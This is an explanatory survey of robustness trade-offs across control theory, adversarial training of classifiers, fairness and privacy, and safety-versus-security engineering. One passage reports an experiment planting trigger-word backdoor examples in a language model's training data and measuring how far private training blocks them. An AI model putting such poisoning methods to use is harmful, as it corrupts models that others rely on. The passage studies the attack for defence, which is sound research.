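The range of frequencies is infinite, but an engineer can spread the deterioration over only part of it. In the example, spreading the 2.30 from 1 to 1,000 rad/s would raise |S| by only a quarter of a per cent. *Respect the Unstable* (Gunter Stein, 2003), the printed version of a 1989 lecture, argues that even so small an increase requires the loop to respond in a precisely known way over the whole range. Physical systems stop doing so beyond some frequency, because parts bend, computers sample and motors lag. Stein called this limit the available bandwidth.

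Stein's simplest example is balancing a stick on the hand. A stick of length ℓ with its mass at the top has an unstable pole at p = √(g/ℓ), where g is the acceleration of gravity, so a shorter stick falls faster. If |S| is constant over the available bandwidth Ωa, Bode's integral gives it a minimum value of exp(πp/Ωa). Stein put the human bandwidth limit at 10 to 15 rad/s. At 12 rad/s, the minimum is about 2.3 for a one-metre stick, 4.5 for 30 centimetres and 13 for 10 centimetres, which explains why people can't balance something as short as a pencil.

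The X-29, an American research aeroplane with forward-swept wings, was about as hard to control as a 30-centimetre stick. Its lift acted ahead of its centre of gravity, so raising the nose produced more lift, which raised the nose further. Designers accept such instability because it improves efficiency and manoeuvrability. At subsonic speeds the X-29's unstable pole reached 6 rad/s. Stein assumed an available bandwidth of 40 rad/s and asked for good performance up to Ω₁ = 3 rad/s. In the best case |S| rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁ and then stays flat at a peak M. Putting that shape into the integral gives

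ln M = (πp + Ω₁) / Ωa = (18.8 + 3) / 40,

so M is at least about 1.7. Military rules required a phase margin of 45 degrees, meaning that the loop had to tolerate an extra lag of an eighth of a cycle. The best shape achieved 35. Several design teams had argued for years about what the others were doing wrong, and the aeroplane flew only because the authorities relaxed the requirement. It completed 374 test flights without incident.

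The available bandwidth, unlike the integral, is an estimate. In *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, NASA's Jared Grauer integrated ln|S| for one detailed model of the X-29 with three versions of the control loop and got 9.5872 each time, exactly π times the unstable pole. He also confirmed the figure of 40 rad/s, but not Stein's explanation for it. Stein had attributed the limit to the bending fuselage and the computer's sampling rate, but the fuselage began to bend only at about 70 rad/s, and Grauer traced the limit to the actuators and the control law together. A filter that advances the timing of the correction had raised the usable range from about 16 rad/s to 40, so some of what looked like a hardware limit depended on the design.

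Grauer then applied the method to the X-59, NASA's quiet supersonic aeroplane. The X-59 is about half as unstable as the X-29, but its structure also starts to bend at about half the frequency. Bandwidths guessed from the hardware made the method's predictions too optimistic. Grauer concluded that the method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

Stein also warned about the size of disturbances. If the action u in ẋ = px + u cannot exceed U in magnitude, no permitted action can stop x from growing once it is greater than U/p. The Saab JAS-39, an unstable Swedish fighter, crashed in 1989 and 1993 after oscillations in which its control surfaces could not move fast enough. A controller with a lower bandwidth doesn't require such fast movements, but Bode's integral implies that its sensitivity will be higher.

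### Best on average, with no guaranteed margin

Within the limits set by Bode's integral, engineers often choose a controller that minimises an average. The linear-quadratic regulator (LQR) minimises the expected value of a weighted sum of squared errors and squared actions. If the controller can measure every state variable, the resulting loop is also robust. It stays stable as long as the actual gain is more than half its design value, and it has a phase margin of at least 60 degrees.

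Usually the sensors measure only some of the state, so the engineer adds a Kalman filter, which combines the noisy readings with a model's predictions to estimate the rest with the least average error. The controller and filter together, known as LQG (G for the Gaussian noise assumed), are still optimal on average. But *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* (Doyle, 1978) showed that they have no guaranteed margin.

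His proof is an example with two state variables:

ẋ₁ = x₁ + x₂ + w, ẋ₂ = x₂ + m·u + w, y = x₁ + v.

The sensor measures y, and w and v are random noise of intensity σ and 1. The controller minimises the average of q(x₁ + x₂)² + u², and its filter assumes that the actuator gain m is exactly 1. Doyle showed that the loop can be stable only if

1 − (d + f − 4)/(2df) < m < 1 + 1/(df),

where f = 2 + √(4 + q) and d = 2 + √(4 + σ). With q = σ = 60, both f and d equal 10, so the loop fails if the actuator is 1 per cent stronger than the model assumes, or 8 per cent weaker. Larger values of q and σ narrow the range without limit. Even the smallest values allow an excess of only 6.25 per cent.

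This fragility comes from the method. Because the system has two unstable poles, Bode's integral limits the robustness of every controller, but not this severely. An ordinary controller that reacts to the error, its running total and its rate of change can stabilize the same system with a phase margin of 46 degrees. Doyle suggested fixing the problem within LQG by designing the filter for added fictitious noise, so that it relies less on its model. In his example, strong fictitious noise at the control input restores almost all of the 60-degree phase margin, but the filter is then no longer the most accurate one for the real noise.

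### Designing for the worst disturbance

H-infinity design minimises a worst case rather than an average. The chosen controller minimises the largest ratio of total cost to total squared disturbance that any disturbance can produce. The square root of that largest ratio is the H-infinity norm.

On carpet, the delivery robot rolls exactly as far as ordered, apart from any slip. At each push it orders a share a of the remaining distance, so u = −a·x, and the cost of the push is x² + u². If the slip is random with variance 1, the average cost is (1 + a²)/(2a − a²). For a between 0 and 1, the worst disturbance is a constant slip w. The robot then settles w/a from its target, and the ratio of cost to squared slip is (1 + a²)/a².

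| Share of the distance ordered | Average cost under random slip | Worst-case ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 (best on average) | 1.62 | 3.62 |
| 0.8 | 1.71 | 2.56 |
| 1 (best in the worst case) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

The H-infinity controller performs 24 per cent worse on average but cuts the worst case by 45 per cent. Setting a = 0.8 achieves well over half of that cut and makes average performance 6 per cent worse. With a = 1, the robot corrects each error completely at the next push, so every pattern of slip does the same harm per unit of slip. The controller removes the peak in the response by raising the response everywhere else.

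If the worst-case ratio is r, the loop is also guaranteed to stay stable under any model error that displaces the robot by less than √((x² + u²)/r) at each push. If the floor slopes away from the drop-off point and carries the robot outwards by a fraction of its distance from that point at each push, the controller with a = 0.618 tolerates fractions up to 0.618, and the H-infinity controller tolerates fractions up to 1. If the wheels roll too far instead, the first controller tolerates up to 3.2 times the ordered distance, but the H-infinity controller tolerates only twice that distance. The H-infinity design therefore improves the guarantee for the whole class of errors but can reduce the margin against a particular error.

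### How fast the price rises

Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Linear-Quadratic Control*, derived bounds on this price for linear systems in general. They borrowed the idea of adversarial training, in which engineers train an image classifier on deliberately altered inputs, and applied it to

x(t+1) = A·x(t) + B·u(t) + w(t) + δ(t).

Here w is random noise, and δ is a disturbance chosen by an opponent who sees the state, the action and the noise so far. The average squared disturbance may not exceed a budget ε. The problem reduces to ordinary LQR without the opponent and to H-infinity control without the noise. Lee and colleagues proved that when both are present, the best controller is a fixed linear rule from the H-infinity family, and they gave a search that finds it.

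The family has one parameter, γ, which sets how much each unit of disturbance costs the opponent. At large γ the opponent is negligible and the controller approaches LQR. At the smallest feasible γ it becomes the H-infinity controller. Lee and colleagues bounded the extra average cost from above and below when only the noise is present and its variance is σ_w². For sufficiently large γ,

- the extra cost is at most of order σ_w²·γ⁻⁴/ν;
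- it is at least of order σ_w²·γ⁻⁴·η².

The number ν measures how strongly the actions can move the system in the direction they influence least, and η measures how strongly disturbances can move the system when LQR controls it. Halving γ multiplies the extra cost by about 16. The results for the robot on carpet roughly match this. Lowering γ² from 40 to 10, which halves γ, raises its average cost above the optimum from 0.0004 to 0.007, a factor of about 18.

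A controller gives up more performance for robustness when its actions have little effect on some part of the state. Lee and colleagues tested this on a system with a position and a velocity. The action changes only the velocity, and a coefficient ρ sets how much the velocity moves the position. As they lowered ρ from 1.2 to 0.3, the gap between the LQR controller and the robust one widened. They also simulated a Boeing 747's pitch control with a budget of 0.5. Under pure noise, LQR did best and the robust controller did nearly as well. Against the worst-case opponent, and under noise whose average drifted slowly, the robust controller beat LQR, a pure H-infinity design and a mixed design.

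The analysis so far assumes that the controller can measure the whole state. *Performance-Robustness Tradeoffs in Adversarially Robust Control and Estimation* (2023) extends it to controllers that must estimate the state from sensor data. Weak actuators and uninformative sensors then worsen each other's effects, and robustness reduces performance even more.

### When the sensor is a trained network

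Learned perception adds an error whose size the engineer must estimate from data. In *Accuracy Prevents Robustness in Perception-based Control*, Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti (2019) studied a vehicle that locates itself with a trained network. They assumed the network is right on average and that the engineer estimated the variance R of its errors from the training images. In rain, the true variance may be much larger than R.

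A small example shows the conflict. Suppose the delivery robot's camera measures how far a person stands from the centre line of the corridor. People's positions vary with variance 1, in square metres, and the camera's error has variance R. The robot multiplies the reading by a gain K to get its estimate, with a mean squared error of

(1 − K)² + K²·R.

The error grows with R at the rate K², which is the estimator's sensitivity. When R = 0.1, the most accurate choice is the Kalman gain, K = 0.91, with an error of 0.09. If the lights fail and R rises to 2.5, the error at that gain rises to 2.07, which is worse than the error of 1 from ignoring the camera (K = 0). A more cautious choice, K = 0.5, has an error of 0.28 in good light and 0.88 in bad light.

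Al Makdah and colleagues proved that constant-gain linear filters for any stable linear system face the same trade-off between accuracy and sensitivity. For each limit on nominal error, they gave a formula for the least sensitive filter. Its sensitivity strictly decreases as the limit rises, from the Kalman filter, which is the most accurate and the most sensitive, to a filter that ignores the sensor.

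Al Makdah and colleagues then simulated a vehicle following a set path, with a variance of 0.1 in nominal conditions and 2.5 in bad ones. The controller with the Kalman filter kept closer to the path in nominal conditions, and the one with a robust filter kept closer in bad conditions. In another test, they used perception errors from clear and rainy weather in the driving simulator CARLA. These errors do not follow the bell curve that the proof assumes, but the most accurate of six filters was again the most sensitive. They also searched numerically over whole controllers and found a similar trade-off for tracking cost, though they did not prove one.

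The conflict arises only when the filter has no information that conditions have changed. If the robot were given the new R of 2.5, it would lower its gain to 0.29 and have an error of 0.71, which is lower than with either fixed gain. The theorem doesn't cover filters that estimate the noise as they run. Such a filter takes time to detect the change and uses the old gain until then.

### Which limits apply to a learned controller?

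Actuator limits apply to every controller. If a disturbance pushes an unstable system beyond the point where the actuators' strongest action can hold it, no controller can bring it back, however well trained.

Bode's integral applies to every linear controller with fixed settings that stabilises a linear system and meets the condition on poles and zeros, whether an engineer derived the settings or a program learned them. A neural-network controller is nonlinear, but if it is smooth and its weights stay fixed, it responds to small disturbances around a steady state like its linear approximation, to which the integral applies under the same conditions. Training can make the controller cancel one troublesome vibration, but it will then amplify others. The integral no longer applies for large disturbances or a controller that keeps changing. Such a controller may do better, although its hardware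 still responds late.

The bounds of Lee and colleagues and the theorem of Al Makdah and colleagues are narrower because both compare fixed linear rules on linear systems. A controller that could infer from recent disturbances whether it faces noise or an opponent might switch between rules and avoid some of the performance loss. However, some of the caution in robust design is unavoidable. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) describes a class of systems with learned perception for which the robustness condition in its guarantee is necessary as well as sufficient, so a designer who relaxes it can lose stability.

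For most learned controllers, the main practical difficulty is getting a trustworthy bound on the model's error. A robust design needs that bound as an input, and a looser bound reduces average performance more, though the bound may tighten as data arrive. Schoellig and colleagues list what each family of methods provides. A linear model fitted by least squares comes with error bounds that support proofs of robust stability. Bayesian linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of functions chosen in advance, also gives bounds, but they are too tight if those functions cannot represent the real dynamics. For model-free reinforcement learning, which uses no model of the dynamics, they list the closed-loop guarantees as "none intrinsic". The engineer then has no γ to adjust and can only estimate the margins by disturbing the system in tests, which may miss the worst disturbance.

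## What does robustness cost a trained model?

Adversarial training, like H-infinity design for controllers, improves performance under the worst permitted change to an input but usually lowers average performance. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured both effects on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The attacker could change every pixel by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. Ordinary training gave 93.8 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs and 0 per cent under attack, while adversarial training gave 83.5 and 43.5 per cent. Since 2018 researchers have disagreed about whether such losses in accuracy are inherent to robustness or result from the training methods.

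### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training solves a problem with a maximum inside a minimum:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(z + δ, y; θ) ].

Here z is an image, y its correct label, θ the model's weights and δ the attacker's change. The loss L is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so engineers approximate it, one batch of images at a time:

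1. Start from the image, usually with a little random noise added.
2. Compute for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it raises the loss, and move it a small step in that direction.
3. Pull back any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value, and repeat from step 2.
4. Adjust the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019) repeated the inner steps of training ten times for each weight update. They estimated that robust training is usually more than ten times slower than standard training, although later methods removed most of this slowdown.

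The approximation also affects the measurements. An attack finds a bad change to the image, which may not be the worst one, so robust accuracy measured by an attack can be too high. Zhang and colleagues list five earlier defences whose robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to between 0 and 15 per cent under a stronger attack. Some researchers therefore report certified robust accuracy, which can be too low because it counts only the images for which they can prove that no permitted change alters the model's answer.

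### A task where the conflict is unavoidable

*Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) compared 18 classifiers trained in the ordinary way for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and found that the more accurate ones were easier to fool. On its fitted curve, as accuracy rises from 60 to 80 per cent, the change an attacker needs to make to an image shrinks by about two-thirds.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) describes a task in which no classifier can avoid a conflict between accuracy and robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p, say 0.95, and −y otherwise. Another d features are only weakly related to the label, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

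With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, each weak feature is almost useless alone, since its noise is over thirty times its signal. Averaging them cancels most of the noise, and the sign of the average matches the label 99.9 per cent of the time. An attacker who can shift every feature by up to ε = 2η = 0.06 can move each weak feature's mean from ηy to −ηy, which reduces the same classifier's accuracy to 0.1 per cent. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 can't change its sign.

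Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most

δ · p/(1 − p)

against this attacker. (This δ is a share of errors, not a change to an image.) With p = 0.95 and δ = 0.01, the limit is 19 per cent.

The bound holds because attacked inputs look like a rare type of ordinary input. In 5 per cent of ordinary cases the reliable feature is wrong, and the weak features together are almost always right. A classifier with 99 per cent clean accuracy is wrong in only 1 per cent of all cases, so it must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of the cases where the two disagree. When the attacker reverses the weak features in the other 95 per cent of cases, this creates disagreements that the classifier can't distinguish from natural ones. It follows the weak features just as often there, so it gets at most a fifth of that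 95 per cent right.

If clean accuracy drops to 96 per cent, the limit on robust accuracy rises to 76 per cent, and if it drops to 95 per cent, the limit rises to 95 per cent. A classifier that uses only x₁ achieves 95 per cent on both. Robustness therefore lowers clean accuracy by about five points here. More data would not reduce this loss, because the proof covers even a classifier designed with full knowledge of the probabilities. If x₁ were perfectly reliable (p = 1), a classifier could use it alone without losing any accuracy, and the conflict would disappear.

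### TRADES and its weight β

Engineers who accept some loss of clean accuracy still have to decide how much. Zhang and colleagues split robust error into two parts: the share of images that the model gets wrong anyway, and the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary, where an attacker can change the answer. Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

L(f(z), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(z), f(z + δ)),

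where f(z) is the list of probabilities that the model assigns to the labels. The second term does not contain the correct label. It measures how far an attacker can move the model's output from its own answer on the unaltered image. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes it as a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.

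The weight β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets the price of inconsistency. At β = 0 only ordinary training is left. A very large β favours a model that gives the same answer to everything, like the detector that always reports an empty corridor. They trained one network on CIFAR-10 at ten settings in between, including these four:

| β | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
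| 0.1 | 91.3 | 26.5 |
| 1 | 87.0 | 44.7 |
| 3 | 83.8 | 49.7 |
| 5 | 81.7 | 50.6 |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robust accuracy by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it further to 5 adds only 6 points of robust accuracy and lowers clean accuracy by another 5. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by a quarter of a point.

A larger network trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 reached 84.9 per cent clean and 56.6 per cent robust accuracy, better on both counts than the smaller network at β = 3. The smaller network's results therefore do not form the Pareto frontier for CIFAR-10, and part of the apparent loss of accuracy from robust training was due to the network's size.

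### Are real images like the model?

Zhang and colleagues motivated TRADES with another artificial task, a line cut into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. An attack that can move any point by ε can always push it into the wrong stripe, so a classifier that is perfect on unaltered inputs fails on every attacked one. Yang and colleagues argued that real photographs from different classes are much farther apart than this. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference in any one pixel, with pixel values running from 0 to 1. The standard attack on CIFAR-10 has ε = 0.031, while the closest two training images from different classes were 0.212 apart, nearly seven times as far. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the ratio was three after they removed three faulty images out of 73,257.

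Yang and colleagues also proved that if images of different classes are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is perfectly accurate and robust to any change smaller than r. It assigns each input to the class with the nearest possible image. An image moved by less than r is still less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification doesn't change. They concluded that the conflict between accuracy and robustness in image classification comes from current training methods. In their view, the task of Tsipras and colleagues doesn't apply to images because its two classes follow bell curves, which extend indefinitely and so overlap.

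The measurement supports a weaker conclusion, because a sample from the overlapping task would pass the same test. Among 50,000 examples with 10,000 weak features each, any two from opposite classes will almost certainly differ by more than 4 in at least one feature, over sixty times the 0.06 by which the attacker can change each feature. Yet no classifier for that task is both accurate and robust. To fool a classifier, an altered input only has to resemble a typical member of the other class, and it need not be close to any collected example. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem concerns all images that could occur, while their measurements cover only images already collected. They expect close pairs to be rare, but the conflict in the task of Tsipras and colleagues does not come from rare close pairs.

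People recognise photographs accurately even after small changes to the pixels, which suggests that a classifier can be both robust and accurate. Tsipras and colleagues reply that trained models outscore people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile patterns that people ignore. If so, human eyesight shows that a robust classifier can be accurate, but not that it can match the best fragile one.

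Yang and colleagues' case against the training methods is stronger. Their adversarially trained network had a robust accuracy of about 93 per cent on the CIFAR-10 images it was trained on, but only 43.5 per cent on new ones. It could represent robust answers but did not generalise. They then added dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. On SVHN, dropout raised the clean accuracy of TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9 to 94.1 per cent and its robust accuracy from 54.4 to 62.4 per cent. Since both rose, the training method had caused some of the earlier conflict. On CIFAR-10, dropout also improved both accuracies for TRADES, but with plain adversarial training it raised clean accuracy by 1.7 points and lowered robust accuracy by 0.4. None of the robust networks matched the 93.8 per cent clean accuracy that ordinary training achieved on CIFAR-10.

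### How much more data would help?

A robust classifier can exist but require more data than anyone could realistically collect. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, proved this with a task that has many large features and one tiny one. Each large feature is +1 or −1 at random, and an arbitrary rule assigns a label to every combination of them. The tiny feature directly encodes the label. A classifier can quickly learn to read the tiny feature and be right every time, but an attacker can erase that feature, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule that links the large features to the label.

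Sixteen large features have 65,536 combinations. A thousand training examples cover at most 1.5 per cent of them, and the classifier does no better than chance on the rest, so its robust accuracy, averaged over all possible rules, is at most 50.8 per cent. Each additional large feature doubles the number of examples needed to cover the same share. This is a worst case, because the rule has no structure, while the labels of photographs surely have some.

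Prach and Lampert therefore looked in CIFAR-10 for the faint but useful patterns that both theories require, and found them. They broke the images down into 3,072 components, ordered from most to least variation across the images. Removing the first 512 left only about 2 per cent of the variation, yet an ordinary network trained on the remainder still classified about 85 per cent of new images correctly. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02 per cent of the variation, too little for any robust classifier to use, but an ordinary network still reached 39 per cent accuracy on them, compared with 10 per cent for guessing.

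The gap on CIFAR-10 remains wide. Prach and Lampert built a single architecture that reached either 93.2 per cent clean accuracy or 61.7 per cent certified robust accuracy, depending on the loss they trained it with. (Their attacker has a limit on the total change to the image, not on each pixel, so the figures are not comparable with those for TRADES.) Three possible remedies had different effects:

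- **Data.** Each doubling of the training set added about five points of certified robust accuracy. Images produced by a generative model continued the trend.
- **Computation.** Longer training on the same images helped much less, and the gains levelled off.
- **Model size.** Their networks could already fit the training images robustly, so capacity was not the bottleneck at this amount of data.

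If each doubling of the data adds five points, closing a gap of 31.5 points would take about eighty times as much data, or some 4 million images. The true figure is probably higher, because the curve flattens near the top. Prach and Lampert cite a 2024 study of attacks that limit the change to each pixel, in which Bartoldson and colleagues concluded that matching human performance on CIFAR-10 with the techniques of the time would take far more computation than training a large language model.

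Rising robust accuracy does not refute Tsipras and colleagues, because a classifier can reach 95 per cent robust accuracy even on the task they constructed to show that robustness can require giving up clean accuracy. A robust classifier that matched the clean accuracy of the best ordinary one on CIFAR-10 would show that this trade-off does not hold there.

### Natural change is a different problem

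All of these figures concern an attacker who makes small changes. Robustness to natural change depends on other features of the input. If the delivery robot's perception network recognises a corridor by its blue carpet, an attacker who can shift each pixel by 8 out of 255 can't turn the carpet grey, but the network may fail when the company replaces the carpet with a grey one. By contrast, faint patterns, such as the weak features of Tsipras and colleagues, can be just as informative in every fresh sample and fail only when somebody deliberately reverses them. Yang and colleagues themselves warn that small pixel changes cover little of what a driverless car has to withstand.

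Robustness to natural change conflicts with accuracy when a model relies on shortcuts, patterns that predict well only where the engineers collected their data. Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, simulated a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Its inputs include laboratory results, which reflect real risk, and artefacts of each hospital's equipment and record-keeping, which do not. A model that uses the artefacts is more accurate at familiar hospitals but less reliable at a new one. Ignoring everything specific to a hospital would also be a mistake, because hospitals' policies differ in ways that affect readmission. In the simulation, the method that was most reliable at an unseen hospital used training data from many hospitals.

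### When engineers train in several properties

A defence against one threat can change how exposed a model is to another. The survey *A.I. Robustness* (2022) describes studies in which adversarial training widened the differences in accuracy and robustness between groups of data, a fairness problem that does not show up in average accuracy. *AMULET* (Waheed, Duddu and Szyller, 2025) presents a software library for measuring such side effects systematically.

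In one experiment, Waheed and colleagues tested whether private training also protects against poisoning. Private training limits the influence of each training record and adds noise, so that the finished model reveals little about any one person. A smaller privacy budget means stricter privacy. In a backdoor attack, a form of poisoning, an attacker plants training examples that teach the model to give a chosen answer whenever a trigger word appears. The researchers adapted a three-billion-parameter language model to judge whether a text was positive or negative, and planted different numbers of poisoned examples among the 67,349 training examples.

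| Poisoned examples | Attack success, ordinary training (%) | Private training, budget 8 (%) | Private training, budget 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67 | 98.9 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| 673 | 99.9 | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| 3,367 | 100 | 97.3 | 98.6 |

Private training stopped the small attack but not the large one, because limiting each record's influence helps little when thousands of records push the model the same way. It lowered clean accuracy by up to 2 points at the looser privacy budget and up to 7.6 at the stricter one. Testing only one attack size could have given a misleading picture of whether private training protects against poisoning.

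Their other results were weaker. Adversarial training had no consistent effect on how well an attacker could infer a person's race or sex from the model's outputs. It often made a model easier to copy. On a set of face photographs, a stolen copy's agreement with the original rose from 88 to nearly 100 per cent. But the original had also become less accurate, and at the strongest setting it was barely robust, so the result may not hold for better defences.

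Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that published findings on robustness and privacy are inconsistent. Some studies found that the two reinforce each other, and others that private training reduces robustness or that adversarial training leaks more about the training data. Hsu and colleagues found a further conflict when engineers keep a Rashomon set, a collection of different models with nearly the same accuracy. If an attack defeats one model, the operator can switch to another that the attack does not fool, which is closer to resilience than to robustness. But each additional model that an outsider can inspect reveals more of the training data. On records from COMPAS, a tool for predicting reoffending, more varied sets of decision trees withstood attacks better but allowed a more accurate reconstruction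 of the data.

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, note that equally accurate models can differ in robustness, fairness and privacy, so an engineer can sometimes improve one of these without losing accuracy by choosing among them. An operator who needs only one model can do this without disclosing the others.

### Insensitive to what?

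Binkyte and colleagues offer a common explanation for these conflicts. Each property requires the model's behaviour to stay the same under some change, and the changes differ:

- Fairness requires it when a protected attribute such as age or sex changes.
- Privacy requires it when one person's record enters or leaves the training data.
- Robustness requires it when the surroundings change, such as the hospital.
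- Explainability requires it under irrelevant changes, and a predictable response to relevant ones.

A model is more accurate on familiar data when it uses everything that helps prediction. If age predicts readmission, a model that ignores everything connected with age loses accuracy. Binkyte and colleagues argue that engineers should instead draw a graph of what causes what and block only the unwanted paths. In their simulation, age affects readmission partly through laboratory results, a path they consider legitimate, and partly through the type of insurance, a path they consider unfair.

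A general fairness penalty weakened both routes. It reduced accuracy and explainability, and did not help at the unseen hospital. Adding noise to every input also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still work out a patient's insurance from the other data. A model that used the graph to drop the unwanted inputs scored best on fairness, privacy and explainability.

These properties may be harder to reconcile in practice than in the simulation. Binkyte and colleagues define privacy by the effect of one person's record, but test it by whether an attacker can infer the patient's insurance. They test fairness by how much the prediction depends on insurance, so removing that one input improves both scores. They describe the example as a proof of concept built to show the conflicts clearly, and acknowledge that some conflicts will remain and that a wrong graph can make a model insensitive to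 the wrong things.

A correct causal graph would not settle the dispute over adversarial examples either. The weak features in the task that Tsipras and colleagues use are not spurious, although Binkyte and colleagues cite that work as an example of accuracy gained from spurious signals. The label produces these features in the same way in every sample, so a causal graph gives no reason to drop them. The only reason to drop them is that an attacker can reverse them, and a model that drops them loses accuracy whenever there is no attacker.

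## When do safety and security measures work against each other?

Safety and security measures conflict when they require opposite actions from the same component at the same time, or when an attacker can misuse one of them. An emergency door, which must let people out in a fire and keep intruders from entering at night, shows both problems. Nigam, Pretschner and Ruess (2018) use such a door in *Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* to show how a program can find a conflict before the lock is installed.

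### A door with two rules

The fire engineer wants the door unlocked whenever the detector signals a fire. The security engineer wants it locked unless somebody has authenticated, for example with a card or a code. As logical rules, with ⇒ for "implies" and ¬ for "not", the two requirements are

SigFire ⇒ ¬DoorLock

¬Auth ⇒ DoorLock.

Both rules mention DoorLock, so they may conflict. To check, Nigam and colleagues gave the rules to DLV, a logic programming solver that treats a statement as true only if some rule supports it. They let each input be true or false, defined a contradiction as deriving both "locked" and "not locked", and searched for every case that contains one. DLV found a contradiction in one of the four possible cases, when there is a fire and nobody is authenticated.

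They then changed the security rule so that it applies only when there is no fire:

¬Auth and ¬SigFire ⇒ DoorLock.

This removes the contradiction, but an intruder who sets off the fire detector can now enter without a card. The rule also relies on the signal being correct. If a fire burns through the detector's cable and the lock treats a dead cable as "no fire", the door stays locked with people behind it. If the lock treats a dead cable as a fire, an intruder can open the door by cutting the cable. Adding a condition on SigFire can't solve this problem, because a dead cable carries no information about whether there is a fire.

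Putting a push bar on the inside of the door would help more than changing the rule. Anyone could then leave without authenticating, and the lock could keep outsiders out regardless of the detector's output. Most of the conflict came from using one lock signal for both entry and exit.

DLV finds only contradictions between rules that somebody has written down, and this encoding leaves out time. *Addressing Safety and Security Contradictions in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sun, Mohan and colleagues, 2009) proposed an earlier method that models part of how the system runs, using a tool called Maude. Nigam and colleagues expect that such a model could also reveal conflicts over delays.

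### Four relations

Conflict is one of four relations between safety and security that *Towards Interdependent Safety Security Assessments using Bowties* (2022) takes from earlier literature:

- **Conditional dependency.** One property requires the other. An airbag is not safe if an intruder can easily set it off at any time.
- **Mutual reinforcement.** A measure for one property also serves the other. Engineers add a checksum to a message so that the receiver notices accidental corruption. A message authentication code, computed with a secret key, also reveals deliberate changes, so Nigam and colleagues consider the checksum redundant once the code is there.
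- **Antagonism.** The two sets of requirements or measures conflict, as with the emergency door.
- **Independence.** Neither affects the other. The delivery robot's rubber bumper has no bearing on how it encrypts the names of the people it delivers to.

*Model-based Joint Analysis of Safety and Security* (2021), a survey, defines these relations for fault trees and attack trees, diagrams that break an accident or an attack down into the events that lead to it. An unwanted event B depends on A if A's occurrence implies B's. For independence, the survey requires both that P(A and B) = P(A)·P(B) and that neither event affects the harm from the other. For example, a jammed door and a hijacked robot may be statistically independent, but they fail the second condition if the jammed door keeps the robot in the room and so reduces the harm it can do.

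### Is security a precondition of safety?

Many engineers consider dependency the most important of these relations. *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security* (Johnson and Kelly, 2019) cites earlier work which concluded that a safety argument deserves little confidence if it ignores security. Control theory supports this view. A control barrier function guarantees the delivery robot's safety only if the controller knows where the robot is, and a replay attack breaks that assumption.

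Attackers also invalidate the usual risk calculations. Suppose an accident requires two independent faults, each with a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year. The chance of both in the same year is one in a million, but an attacker who knows about the pair can cause both at once, and could learn about it from the safety engineers' own fault tree. Johnson and Kelly point out that certification requires a transparent argument for the system's safety, which an attacker can use to find its weaknesses. Safety engineers value openness, but security engineers consider secrecy a legitimate protection, so the two groups may disagree about whether to publish the safety argument.

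A system needs some security to be safe, but adding more security measures doesn't always make it safer. A fire door that opens only with a card is more secure than one with a push bar, but it is also more dangerous because people without a card can't escape through it.

### What authentication costs in stability

Suppose the delivery robot receives its position by radio from cameras in the ceiling. Its makers add an authentication code to every message to stop an intruder from sending false positions. The robot has to check the code before it uses the position, so it acts on older information.

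On the polished tiles, the delay can make the robot unstable. With up-to-date readings, its distance from the drop-off point halves at each push. If every reading arrives one push late, the robot follows

x(k+1) = x(k) − 1.5·x(k−1).

Starting 4 metres short of the drop-off point, the machine rolls to 2 metres past it, then to 8 metres past, 5 metres past, 7 metres short and 14.5 metres short. To make it stable again, the engineer must limit each ordered move to less than two-thirds of the reported distance. If it orders a sixth, it no longer overshoots, but it needs five pushes instead of three to get within half a metre.

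For a controller that acts continuously, a delay of T seconds adds a phase lag of ωT radians at frequency ω. The lag at the crossover frequency, where the loop transfer function L has magnitude 1, reduces the phase margin by the same amount. With a crossover frequency of 20 rad/s, a delay of 10 milliseconds reduces the margin by 0.2 radians, or about 11 degrees. This is about a third of a 35-degree margin, the best available for the X-29.

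Lowering the crossover frequency to 5 rad/s reduces the loss to about 3 degrees, but the loop then corrects disturbances more slowly and may be too slow to stabilize an unstable aircraft. A faster processor or a check that needs less computation would shorten the delay without slowing the controller, so this conflict is over limited time.

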